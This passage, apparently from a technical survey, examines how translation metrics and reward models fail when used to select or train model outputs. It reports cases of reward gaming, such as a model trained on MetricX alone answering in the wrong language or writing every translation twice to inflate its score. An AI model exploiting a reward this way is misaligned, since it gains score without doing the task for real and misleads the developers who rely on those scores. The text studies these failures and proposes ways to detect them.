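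A competition entry would be unlikely to give the same text for every sentence, so tests on competition data could not have revealed this flaw, whether they compared system averages or single translations. Yan and colleagues traced the flaw partly to biases in BLEURT's training data. Adding a constraint on individual words made the metrics more robust and improved the resulting translations.

### Choosing among a model's own translations

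Translation researchers also use metrics to select outputs without training the model any further. In *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, a model writes *n* candidate translations of a sentence *x*, and each candidate serves as a substitute reference for the others. If *M* is the metric, the method returns

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M(x, y_i, y_j)$$

The method selects the candidate that is most similar to the whole set, according to the metric. The usual alternative is *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable next word. Since the model does not change, every candidate is a text it already writes. This makes the method a good test of whether a metric can compare one model's outputs for the same input.

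Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, studied what happens when developers use the same metric, or a related one, both to improve a system and to evaluate it. They call this *metric interference*. They had Tower-v2-7B, a translation model, write 20 candidates for each sentence and selected one by different metrics. These are the results for English to Chinese, where a lower MetricX score is better:

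| Selection | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 |
| By BLEU | 42.99 | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 1.43 |
| By COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 |
| By BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 |

Choosing outputs by their COMET scores raised COMET by more than one point and lowered BLEU by more than four points. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier work finding that, in ordinary comparisons, people prefer a system with a COMET lead of this size more than 90% of the time. They consider that figure too high when the system used COMET to choose its output.

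They then compared the two versions of each translation. For about a third of the sentences, COMET rose while chrF, which counts shared letter sequences, fell. For about 63%, both metrics moved in the same direction. As a control, they compared Tower-v2-7B with its 70-billion-parameter version, both with greedy decoding, and the two metrics agreed on more than 70% of sentences. Interference therefore did not greatly increase disagreement, but when the metrics disagreed, it was nearly always because COMET rose and chrF fell. Even where chrF stayed the same, COMET rose by almost two points on average.

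Evaluating with a different metric, a common precaution, may not help if the two metrics make similar errors. COMET and BLEURT were trained on similar data, and their scores for translations of the same sentence correlated at 0.75. Selecting translations by BLEURT also inflated COMET scores relative to chrF, though less than selecting by COMET did. In the other three translation directions that Pombal and colleagues tested, selecting by either COMET or BLEURT also raised the average score on the other metric.

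Language models used as judges gave similar results. In Chinese-to-English translation, selecting outputs with Prometheus 2, an openly available judge model, raised the Prometheus 2 score from 3.54 to 4.06, but COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99.

Interference was usually weaker when the metric influenced the output less directly. Pombal and colleagues trained Gemma, a small language model, on 80,000 translation examples that a metric had selected from 10 million. This usually produced higher scores than random selection on most metrics, including BLEU. For English to German, however, selecting by xCOMET, a newer metric related to COMET, raised the xCOMET score from 61.2 to 63.0 but lowered BLEU from 21.0 to 16.2 and COMET from 69.3 to 65.5.

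### What human ratings add

BLEU can fall even when translations have not got worse, because a good translation can lose points by using different words from the reference, as the paraphrase in the bridge example did. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that overlap metrics may be biased against translations selected by a learned metric, and leave open how much of the difference is real.

Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, give a clear example of BLEU missing an improvement. They sampled up to 1,024 translations per sentence from models of the Qwen2.5 family and kept the one with the highest score from CometKiwi, a version of COMET that needs no reference. Four bilingual annotators rated 50 English-to-Japanese translations for each setting. The table sets their average ratings beside the BLEU scores for English to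 Chinese:

| Model size | Human rating, one sample | Human rating, best of 1,024 | BLEU, one sample | BLEU, best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 45.7 | 62.2 | 30.4 | 31.7 |
| 7B | 44.7 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 35.4 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 69.8 | 37.5 | 37.7 |
| 32B | 67.1 | 73.0 | – | – |
| 72B | 69.4 | 74.6 | 40.6 | 40.6 |

The human ratings rose by 5 to 23 points, while BLEU barely changed. The ratings and BLEU scores come from different languages, but averages over all six well-resourced language pairs show a similar pattern. BLEU and chrF peaked at 16 to 32 candidates and then declined slightly, whereas the learned metrics kept rising. The exact gains are uncertain because each setting had only 50 sentences, but all five models improved.

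Pombal and colleagues also compared COMET with human scores on English-to-Chinese data from the 2024 WMT competition. The system that selected its output by COMET had larger COMET leads over its competitors than expected from its human scores. They used GPT-4, which the raters judged best, as the comparison. This is evidence that COMET overestimated the improvement, but it does not show that selecting by COMET made the translations worse. To test that, raters would have to compare the same model's output with and without the selection.

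In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) compared translations selected by metrics with translations from greedy decoding. They had Gemini 1.0 Pro generate 128 candidates for each sentence and used various metrics to select one. For six language pairs, raters marked the errors in translations of 400 text segments. In the raters' judgment, selection by a single learned metric did not generally beat greedy decoding, and in four cases it was significantly worse, including MetricX for Chinese to English. Yet other learned metrics scored these four sets of translations significantly higher than the greedy ones.

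The error types suggest what went wrong. These are the average error scores for Chinese user reviews translated into English, where lower is better:

| Selection | Fluency | Accuracy | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.51 | 1.23 | 0.54 | 2.28 |
| By MetricX | 0.22 | 2.36 | 0.35 | 2.93 |
| By COMET | 0.32 | 1.75 | 0.38 | 2.45 |
| By several metrics together | 0.34 | 1.35 | 0.36 | 2.06 |

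Selecting by MetricX more than halved the fluency errors but nearly doubled the accuracy errors. The summarisation experiments showed the reverse, as a ROUGE reward kept much of the content but ruined the language. But the effect of MetricX varied with the material. In English-to-German user reviews, it lowered the accuracy score from 2.32 to 0.89. Kovacs and colleagues found that using a single metric hurt accuracy across most language pairs.

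In one example, a Chinese seller says that an order has not gone out yet but can ship in the afternoon. The greedy translation was clumsy but correct. Selecting with MetricX produced a fluent translation that said the seller did not have the item in stock. The rater gave this version 11 error points, compared with 1 for the greedy translation. MetricX scored the wrong version higher even when given a human reference. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, MetricX compares each candidate only with the other candidates, not with the source sentence, so a mistake that many candidates share can raise a translation's score.

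The learned metrics agreed weakly with the raters about these translations. With the other candidates as references, MetricX had a Kendall's τ of 0.29 for Chinese to English and 0.09 for English to German. For chrF, the values were 0.09 and 0.05. Nearly all the rated texts came from one model, so these figures reflect within-model agreement more closely than the usual competition results do. But Kovacs and colleagues caution that the sample is unrepresentative because the raters saw only translations that some method had selected.

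### Why two human evaluations disagree

Tan's team found large gains from selecting translations by a single learned metric, whereas Kovacs's team found none on average. Part of the difference is probably due to the baselines: Tan's team compared the selected translation with a single random sample, and Kovacs's team compared it with greedy decoding, which usually gives better translations than random sampling. A metric with a weak positive correlation can improve on a random sample and still fall short of greedy decoding, so failing to beat greedy decoding does not imply a negative correlation.

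The quality of the model also matters. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the 3B model gained 17 points, the 7B model 23, and the 72B model 5. Raters judged Gemini's greedy translations to be already better than the human references, which leaves less room for improvement. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that model quality also explains why studies from 2022 and 2023 found benefits from single metrics. Older models often wrote awkward sentences, and a metric that favours fluent text could help to avoid them.

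Tan and colleagues got much worse results for Icelandic. The Qwen models were weak in the language, and their translations often mixed in words from other languages, such as Chinese. As the number of candidates grew, all the learned metrics rose, but BLEU and chrF fell sharply for every model except the largest. In this case the fall in BLEU reflects a visible fault, since an Icelandic reader can't use a text that is partly Chinese.

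### Competitions and attempted corrections

Interference can also distort a public ranking. Pombal and colleagues report that in the 2024 WMT competition, automatic metrics ranked a Tower system that selected its translations by COMET first in all eleven language pairs, but human raters did not. The organisers of the 2025 competition published a preliminary ranking based on automatic metrics and warned that it might favour systems that select their output by such metrics. Human evaluation decided the official ranking.

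Pombal and colleagues tried to correct the inflated scores with a method called MintAdjust. It learns how COMET scores normally relate to the scores of several other metrics, using translations from a system that did not use any metric. It then predicts what COMET score the affected system's translations should have. On comparisons between the affected system and three other strong ones, MintAdjust was slightly more accurate than unadjusted COMET, with a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.685 compared with 0.678. Two other learned metrics, xCOMET and MetricX, were less accurate than COMET, at about 0.65.

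Selecting translations with several metrics worked better. In the most successful version, Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates on each of several learned and overlap metrics, then chose the one with the best average rank. Across all languages, raters found significantly fewer errors in these translations than in the greedy ones. A candidate whose score is far too high on one metric will usually have an ordinary rank on the others, so it is less likely to be chosen.

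### Training a translator on MetricX

Selection can only choose among translations that a model already writes, but reinforcement learning can also make rare kinds of output common, as Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mending the Holes*. They wanted to improve translation for languages with few translations to learn from, so they needed a reward that did not depend on references. They used MetricX-24, which scores a translation from −25 to 0 and can work from the source sentence alone. They describe it as the state of the art among reference-free metrics in the 2024 WMT evaluation.

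They trained LLaMAX3-8B, a multilingual language model, with GRPO on groups of eight translations. They then tested it in 1,414 translation directions, each of which included at least one of seven languages: English, Arabic, Turkish, Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Swahili. The table shows how the model changed under three rewards. The measure spBLEU is a version of BLEU that counts word pieces, so that it works across many languages:

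| Reward | Outputs in the wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU from the seven languages | spBLEU into the seven languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.67% | 83 | 15.73 | 18.81 |
| MetricX only | 92.43% | 40 | 1.47 | 3.27 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79 | 12.38 | 13.71 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.44% | 65 | 18.11 | 20.87 |

With MetricX as the only reward, the model almost stopped translating into the requested language. In one example, where an English sentence about gymnastics was to be translated into Chinese, MetricX gave −2.36 to a Korean translation and −3.08 to an English paraphrase, both close to the best possible score. Outputs in the wrong language can score this well because MetricX's input includes the source sentence and the output but not the target language.

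Liu and colleagues added a program that identifies the language of the output, and they set the reward to −25 when the language was wrong, regardless of the MetricX score. This removed most of the wrong-language outputs, but spBLEU stayed below the starting model's. They attribute this to *over-translation*, meaning fluent additions that have no basis in the source. Average length only partly supports this explanation, because the translations were longer than the references, which averaged 62 tokens, but shorter than the starting model's.

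The other addition rewards translations that cover the source without adding to it. A language model matches words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation. If it finds *a* matches between *m* source words and *n* translated words, the alignment score is 2*a*/(*m* + *n*). This is the same balanced F-score as for ROUGE, except that it counts words with similar meanings instead of identical words.

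The full reward for an output in the right language is the MetricX score plus 20 times the alignment score. Suppose a translation of a ten-word sentence has ten words, of which nine match. Its alignment score is 18/20, which adds 18 points to the reward. Adding five unsupported words lowers the alignment score to 18/25, which adds 14.4 points. The longer version would need a MetricX score 3.6 points higher to make up for the loss.

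With this term at a weight of 20, average length fell to 65 tokens and spBLEU rose above its starting values. In validation tests, spBLEU was 12.9 without the term, 19.7 with a weight of 20, and 16.7 with a weight of 25. Liu and colleagues used spBLEU to choose the weight because they trusted spBLEU more than learned metrics for rare languages, and because training on MetricX could inflate the scores of related metrics.

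Choosing by the learned metrics would have favoured a different reward. With the language check alone, xCOMET was about half a point higher than with both additions, although spBLEU was six to seven points lower. Human ratings cannot settle which version was better, because people compared only the final model with the starting one. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the final model in 42% of cases and judged the two models equal in 34%. For English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and 39%.

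### A gap between levels or a failure on new outputs

These failures need different explanations, and one clearly involves a new kind of output. In a preliminary test, Liu and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on MetricX alone, and it learned to write every translation twice. MetricX works with or without a reference and receives all texts joined together, so it apparently treated the repeated translation as a perfectly matching reference. Ordinary translators do not write this way, so no set of existing translations would have revealed the problem.

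The wrong-language outputs are different because the starting model already produced them 7.67% of the time. If they were spread evenly, about 47% of groups of eight samples would contain at least one, so a test of within-model agreement could have shown that MetricX failed to penalise them. The usual competition data could not have shown this, even with segment-level agreement, if the competing systems nearly always wrote in the requested language. In terms of the causes of decline described earlier, the metric left out an aspect of quality, and training then turned an occasional fault into the usual output.

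The translations that Kovacs and colleagues examined are better evidence that a metric can be less reliable for individual translations than for whole systems. The model did not change, and the candidates were fluent translations in the right language. But learned metrics, which rank translation systems well, often chose a translation with more errors than the one from greedy decoding.

### Reward models that learn to tell translators apart

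A reward model can also learn to recognize which system produced a translation instead of how good the translation is. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve the translation of informal Chinese video subtitles into English. They trained a reward model to prefer translations by GPT-4o to those by Qwen2.5-7B, the model they wanted to improve. It picked GPT-4o's version 99.5% of the time, which they attribute to the uniformity of the data.

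But a consistent difference in style would be enough to tell the two translators apart, so the reward model's accuracy might not reflect how well it can identify the best of Qwen's own translations. When Li and colleagues used this reward model in training, its scores rose steadily, but the translations were worse than those from ordinary supervised training on the same texts. Some included content that was absent from the source. Even so, reinforcement learning raised Qwen's average accuracy score, as judged by GPT-4o, from 2.52 to 2.69. Supervised training raised it to 2.97.

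Li and colleagues then retrained the reward model on Qwen's latest translations and repeated the reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose to 3.28, presumably because the reward model had been trained on the kinds of translation Qwen now produced, but fell back to 3.06 after another round. However, GPT-4o supplied the model translations as well as the ratings, so some of the gain may reflect similarity to GPT-4o's style.

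On news translation, they also had the reward model predict BLEU scores and added this prediction to the reward. The table shows the results for English to Chinese after each round:

| | BLEU, preferences only | CometKiwi, preferences only | BLEU, with predicted BLEU | CometKiwi, with predicted BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.5 | 65.4 | 31.5 | 65.4 |
| Round 1 | 33.3 | 69.6 | 34.8 | 69.1 |
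| Round 2 | 31.7 | 70.8 | 38.6 | 69.7 |
| Round 3 | 30.1 | 71.9 | 39.4 | 72.6 |

Without the BLEU term in the reward, CometKiwi kept rising while BLEU fell after the first round. With the term, both rose. For English to German, which was not part of the training, both scores fell below their starting values under either reward.

Tan and colleagues report a similar effect in a reproduction of MT-R1-Zero, another method that trains Qwen2.5 models with GRPO. In English-to-Chinese translation, a 3B model trained with a larger version of CometKiwi as its only reward scored 22.9 on BLEU, compared with 30.4 for an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size. It also scored slightly lower on xCOMET, a metric related to CometKiwi. When the reward also included BLEU, the trained model reached 34.3 on BLEU and scored slightly higher than the ordinary model on xCOMET. A 7B model trained with CometKiwi alone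 gained more than four points on xCOMET but lost more than seven on BLEU. Without human ratings of these translations, it is unclear whether the 7B model got better or worse.

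## How to test a metric before training on it

Overlap metrics sometimes work as training rewards. Chang and colleagues trained chat models with BLEU as the only reward, and their best model scored almost as high as one trained with a modern reward model. A useful test has to distinguish cases like this from the failures in summarisation.

### BLEU as a reward for chat models

Chang and colleagues first measured how well BLEU predicts which of two chat answers a person prefers. They used 889 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena where the user had picked a winner. The site has no reference answers, so they had strong language models write some. With five references per question, the answer with the higher BLEU score was the user's choice in 74.2% of pairs. A reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 76.7%, and choosing the longer answer reached 65.1%.

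Agreement depended heavily on the source of the references. A single reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave more than 72% agreement, but one by the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B gave 60.9%, which is worse than choosing by length. References by Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it is a strong model, gave only 69.5%, probably because they were 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared.

One example suggests why counting matching words can work for such questions. A user asked for the world's population in 2000, in both Ukrainian and English. BLEU gave the preferred answer 0.18 and the other 0.10, partly because the preferred answer shared the language headings and the figure 6.1 with the reference. BLEU scores matched users' preferences much less well on mathematics, where correct answers can look very different.

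Chang and colleagues trained with GRPO, using groups of eight answers. They started from 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, and kept the 5,000 on which the untrained model had the lowest BLEU scores. Each prompt had one reference from Tulu 3, a public collection of instructions and answers. People had written nearly half of these references. These references made the reward a different version of BLEU from the one that agreed with users 74.2% of the time.

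The table shows average scores on four benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B received some supervised training beforehand because it could hardly follow instructions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Supervised, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
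| BLEU reward, 1,250 steps | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model, 1,250 steps | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

The random reward hardly helped the larger Qwen model and harmed the smaller one, so the gains from BLEU came from its scores and not just from extra training. But supervised training with the same number of steps did better than BLEU on both Qwen models and about equally well on Llama. Chang and colleagues point out that no comparison between the two methods is entirely fair, because they work so differently.

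GPT-4.1 mini judged the answers on all four benchmarks, so the scores might not reflect faults that people would notice. Chang and colleagues therefore had two people compare answers to 120 prompts. The answers came from the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one trained with BLEU and the other with the reward model, and the raters did not know which version wrote which answer. One rater found the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%.

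These percentages count ties in favour of BLEU, so the reward model's version won outright in 96 of the 240 judgements. Both raters had a preference on only 63 prompts, so there were at least 57 ties, which leaves at most 87 outright wins for BLEU. The raters were co-authors, and their agreement was modest (κ = 0.34). The evaluation shows that BLEU did not ruin the text as ROUGE had in summarisation, but it does not establish that the two models are equally good.

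The BLEU-trained model scored higher than the model trained with the reward model when an automatic check compared facts in their answers with web searches. On questions that needed long answers, it scored 89.0 against 87.0 on one dataset and 54.2 against 50.5 on another. The two models were level on a third.

### Differences from the ROUGE experiments

BLEU penalises a string of fragments more than ROUGE-L does because it uses four-word runs. Its precision and brevity penalty together discourage text that is too long or too short, but Chang and colleagues found that neither precision nor the brevity penalty agreed well with users on its own.

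The references were full answers to instructions, written by people or capable models, whereas the news summarisers had to imitate a site's bullet points. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on references from different sources. The average was 45.3 with references from Tulu 3, 42.9 with o4-mini's and 42.4 with Claude's. Gemini's references gave only 34.6, about the same as no training, although BLEU with those references had agreed with users more often than length did. A likely cause is that Gemini's references averaged about 670 tokens, while training cut answers off at 512.

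Across five models that wrote references, agreement with users correlated at 0.34 with the result of training. Chang and colleagues call this moderately strong, but with five data points it could easily arise by chance. A combination of BLEU and the reward model agreed with users better than either did alone, yet training on it gave a score of 43.9, slightly lower than training on either one.

The choice of prompts had a large effect too. Training on the 1,000 hardest prompts, those with the lowest initial BLEU scores, gave an average of 45.3. The same number of randomly chosen prompts gave 40.7, and the easiest gave 33.4, slightly below the starting model. When an answer already resembles the reference, the remaining differences in score may mostly reflect word choice, which would explain why training on easy prompts didn't help.

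Finally, the starting models had learned from far more varied text than the summarisers of 2017 to 2019 had. They could already write fluently, so broken text was probably rare among the samples that training could reinforce. The training was also only a single pass through 5,000 prompts. Nobody has shown whether quality would keep rising with longer training on BLEU or peak and fall.

The study also leaves open whether BLEU can rank several answers by the same model. Each Chatbot Arena pair had answers from different models, so BLEU may have detected only broad differences between those models. The training results suggest that BLEU gave some useful information about Qwen's own answers, but no human ratings show how much.

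### Does accuracy on preference pairs predict training results?

Developers face the same problem with reward models, which they usually compare by accuracy on a fixed set of preference pairs. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested whether this accuracy predicts how good the trained model will be. They trained ten reward models on preference data in which they had reversed different shares of the labels. Each reward model in turn served as the true standard, with the other nine as imperfect proxies. If *J* is the average true score, π<sub>0</sub> the starting policy, π the policy trained on the proxy and π* the policy trained on the true reward, the result of training is

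$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}$$

The outcome measured was the share of the possible improvement that the proxy achieves. Its Spearman correlation with reward model accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-*n* selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning with PPO. Accuracy is therefore informative, but reward models with similar accuracy sometimes gave very different results.

Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would imply if the only errors were independent, normally distributed noise. They solved the relation numerically, but it also has a short exact form. If *d* is the share of a rise in the proxy score that is real, then

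$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{d}$$

where π is the number 3.14. At 75% accuracy, half of the rise would be real, and at 60%, only a tenth. The measured results did not follow this curve closely. With one reward model as the standard, true quality hardly fell under strong selection, but with another it fell for nearly all the proxies, including some of similar accuracy. Like a correlation, accuracy does not show which kind of error a reward makes.

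In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained T5 models, which are small language models, to answer factual questions, using reward models of varying accuracy for relevance, factuality and completeness. In all three cases, moderately accurate reward models produced the best language models. But the results were scored by other reward models, with accuracies of about 70%, 78% and 71%. These were hardly more accurate than the best reward models in the experiment, so their scores may have identified the wrong language model as best. Chen and colleagues also note that they used only one dataset and one type of reward model. Reward variance may partly explain the paradox, since the reward models that produced the best language models for relevance and completeness gave more varied scores than the most accurate ones. For factuality, however, the reward model that produced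 the best language model gave less varied scores.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found that it matters how a reward model is used. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of which ask a reward model to find the one good answer among four. The study also had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question, all written by a single language model, Tulu 3 8B. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their choices on tests of mathematics, coding and other skills. The wide range of quality among the 113 models raises this correlation.

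For reinforcement learning, the benchmark predicted much less. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores somewhat predicted poor results, but the reward models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good language models, as long as they were well matched to the model being trained. Results dropped sharply when the reward model was built from a different base model or trained on different prompts. In those cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models brought little or no improvement. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the method used to build a good reward model instead of just taking the top one from a ranking.

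These results, like those of Razin and colleagues, suggest testing a reward on outputs from the model to be trained. But Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from this. Accuracy measured on answers from the model they were going to train correlated at 0.64 with the outcome of best-of-*n* selection, compared with 0.75 for accuracy on the original mixture of answers. For PPO, the correlations were 0.65 with the model's own answers and 0.61 with the mixture, a difference too small to favor either.

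The two findings may be compatible. Wen and colleagues built all their reward models from the same Llama model that they later trained, which ruled out the kind of mismatch that caused Malik and colleagues' worst results. The reward models also differed mainly in how many labels were reversed. Such noise may affect every source of text about equally, unlike a metric's consistent bias toward long or fluent outputs. A fixed set of pairs might therefore be enough to compare closely related reward models, but using one to choose between BLEU, COMET and another laboratory's reward model is riskier.

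In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained language models with several reward models and had Chatbot Arena users compare them. Among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, tended to produce worse language models. The paper introduces a benchmark with two parts. One contains 16,038 human preferences between answers from 20 models. The other contains questions whose answers a program can check, with 32 answers per question from a single model.

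In the second part, the best reward model preferred the correct answer to an incorrect one 69% of the time, while choosing the longer answer was right only 46% of the time. Averages can hide serious weaknesses, as with Nemotron-4-340B, a very large reward model that was right for 70% of pairs on general knowledge but only 49% on programming. Gehrmann reports Frick and colleagues' finding that evaluations which emphasise a reward model's weak results predict training outcomes better than its average does.

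### Metrics and reward models on the same tests

Gehrmann argues that researchers should test metrics and reward models on each other's benchmarks. His first example is a translation benchmark for reward models on which nobody had tried a translation metric. He tried the 2022 version of CometKiwi, which has only 550 million parameters, on the hard pairs, where the two translations had similar human scores:

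| Translation | CometKiwi | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 86% | 80% | 79% |
| English to German | 68% | 61% | 69% |
| German to English | 59% | 71% | 62% |
| Chinese to English | 59% | 77% | 76% |

The small metric was the best judge of translations into Chinese and nearly the best for German, but it was much worse for English. A developer who used it for every language pair could therefore end up with a poor reward for English, while one who used a larger model for every pair could spend more compute than necessary on Chinese.

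In his second example, Gehrmann had language models judge whether 7,793 summaries were supported by their articles. A metric trained on similar judgements correlated at 0.59 with the human answers, while the best language model reached 0.50. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters. If the two models rely on the same features, one is a poor check on a policy trained with the other.

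Gehrmann recommends that benchmarks for reward models report agreement on single outputs and check *calibration*, meaning whether the size of a score matches the quality it represents. He classes accuracy on RewardBench 2 as closer to a system-level measure. That is doubtful because the benchmark compares single outputs, namely four answers to one prompt, although the answers come from different models. One part of RewardBench 2 also checks score gaps by testing whether several correct answers get similar scores. Most of the benchmark counts only correct choices, so his point about calibration still holds there.

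Gehrmann does not want the two fields to merge completely. If everyone used the same few scores for both training and evaluation, models could improve on those scores without getting better, and no independent measure would reveal it.

### A test on the model's own outputs

The following test combines parts of these studies. Nobody has yet validated the whole procedure.

1. Have the model to be trained write about eight outputs for each of at least 100 inputs, using the prompts and sampling settings planned for training.
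2. Have several people rate every output without seeing the metric's scores.
3. For each input, count the pairs that the metric orders as the raters do, and check how many of its top choices are good. Then average over the inputs.
4. Calculate the same figures for a rule that always prefers the longer output.
5. Let the metric choose the best of *n* outputs, and plot the average human rating against *n*.
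6. Repeat the evaluation during training, with raters or metrics that do not supply the reward.

Suppose a summariser writes eight summaries of one article, with these invented scores:

| Summary | Metric score | Human rating (0–100) | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 35 | 96 |
| B | 0.41 | 80 | 74 |
| C | 0.39 | 85 | 70 |
| D | 0.36 | 70 | 78 |
| E | 0.33 | 60 | 61 |
| F | 0.30 | 50 | 66 |
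| G | 0.27 | 40 | 52 |
| H | 0.22 | 20 | 58 |

Eight summaries form 28 pairs. The metric orders 21 of them as the raters did, so its pairwise accuracy is 75%. Six of the seven errors involve summary A, which the metric scores highest but the raters ranked seventh. The other error is the order of B and C.

A test on one article is weak evidence, because random scores would order at least 21 of the 28 pairs correctly about 5% of the time. With 100 articles, the average accuracy of random scores would be 50%, with a standard deviation of only 1.4 percentage points. Real ratings will also contain ties, so the accuracy measure that Deutsch, Foster and Freitag proposed is safer than a simple count. The result should be compared with how often people agree with each other. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers often disagreed about two summaries by the same model, so a metric cannot be expected to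 get close to 100%.

Pairwise accuracy gives every pair equal weight, but training pushes the model towards outputs with high scores. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted PPO results better when the test pairs matched very good answers with middling ones. Precision among the top outputs measures how many of the metric's highest-scoring outputs are good. If a rating of at least 70 counts as good, then B, C and D are good. Two of the metric's top three choices (67%) are good, compared with an expected 38% for random choices. But its first choice is bad, so precision is 0% when only that choice is counted. It is therefore best to report precision for more than one number of top choices.

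A rule that always prefers the longer summary gets 17 pairs right, or 61%. The metric does better only because it disagrees with this rule on four pairs and is right on all four. The length rule also makes all seven of the metric's errors. A developer who saw this pattern across many articles should suspect that the metric mostly rewards length. Comparing the metric with length can't reveal other shortcuts, such as copying from the source or using a confident tone, so each of these needs its own simple rule for comparison.

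For best-of-*n* selection, one can average over every possible set of *n* summaries from the eight:

| *n* | Average metric score | Average human rating | Human rating with perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 62.5 | 68.9 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 61.3 | 75.6 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 57.4 | 79.5 |
| 6 | 0.46 | 46.4 | 83.4 |
| 8 | 0.48 | 35.0 | 85.0 |

With two summaries to choose from, A appears in only 7 of the 28 possible pairs, and the metric's choice improves the average rating. With four, the metric picks A half the time, and most of the gain disappears. With all eight, it always picks A, and the result is 20 points worse than a random choice. The metric's 75% accuracy did not indicate this decline. If the average curve over many articles fell in the same way, the metric would need to be corrected before training, for example with a length penalty.

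For larger *n*, rating every sample is too expensive, but people need to rate only the outputs that the metric selects, as in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment with ROUGE. That experiment would have been a good reason not to train on ROUGE, and together with their figures for agreement on summaries by one model, it nearly covers the first five steps.

### What the test can miss

Samples from the starting model can lack the rare outputs that training later makes common. If the model writes a certain kind of bad text once in 1,000 attempts, 800 samples have a 55% chance of containing at least one example. If it does so once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 8%. Developers can add deliberately faulty outputs to the test, such as doubled text or text in the wrong language, but only for faults they have thought of.

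Raters who do not check the source may give a high score to a fluent summary that contains a false claim, and a metric with the same weakness will then appear accurate. This is a particular risk with reward models trained on similar ratings. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that when human approval is used both to train a reward model and to evaluate the result, failures in training and evaluation will be correlated. Raters with more time or expertise than those who supplied the training data can find some of the shared errors.

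The test does not measure reward variance either, so developers have to check that separately for each input. Averages over inputs can also hide a type of prompt on which the metric fails, as it did for Nemotron on programming, so results for each type are worth reporting.

Best-of-*n* selection also explores only a small part of the range that training can reach. Frick and colleagues chose 32 answers per prompt partly because they considered the resulting policy shift similar to PPO's. The best-of-*n* formula gives a KL divergence of about 2.5 for 32 answers, while Stiennon and colleagues' final policies had divergences of 14 and 18. Reaching 14 by selection would take more than three million samples per input. Selection and training change the policy in different ways, so equal divergence does not mean equal risk, but a curve that still rises at *n* = 32 does not show that long training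 is safe.

This is why the evaluation has to continue during training. Developers can regularly sample new outputs for the same inputs, have people compare them with the starting model's, and measure the metric's accuracy again. If the reward keeps rising while human ratings level off or fall, training should stop. Between human evaluations, developers can track a metric that was not used as the reward, though it may share the reward's errors, as COMET and BLEURT did in translation.

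Such checks can also reveal habits that the reward did not obviously encourage. After training with BLEU, Qwen2.5-7B began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references contained the word. Chang and colleagues suspect that training strengthened a slight tendency the model already had. The habit is harmless, but a test on the starting model's outputs would probably not have predicted it.

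Evaluation during training is expensive, and it detects a decline only after the decline has begun. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the result depends on the training method and settings as well as the reward. If a run goes badly, the cause may be the metric or a learning rate that was too high. Training a second copy with the same settings and a different reward helps separate the two causes.
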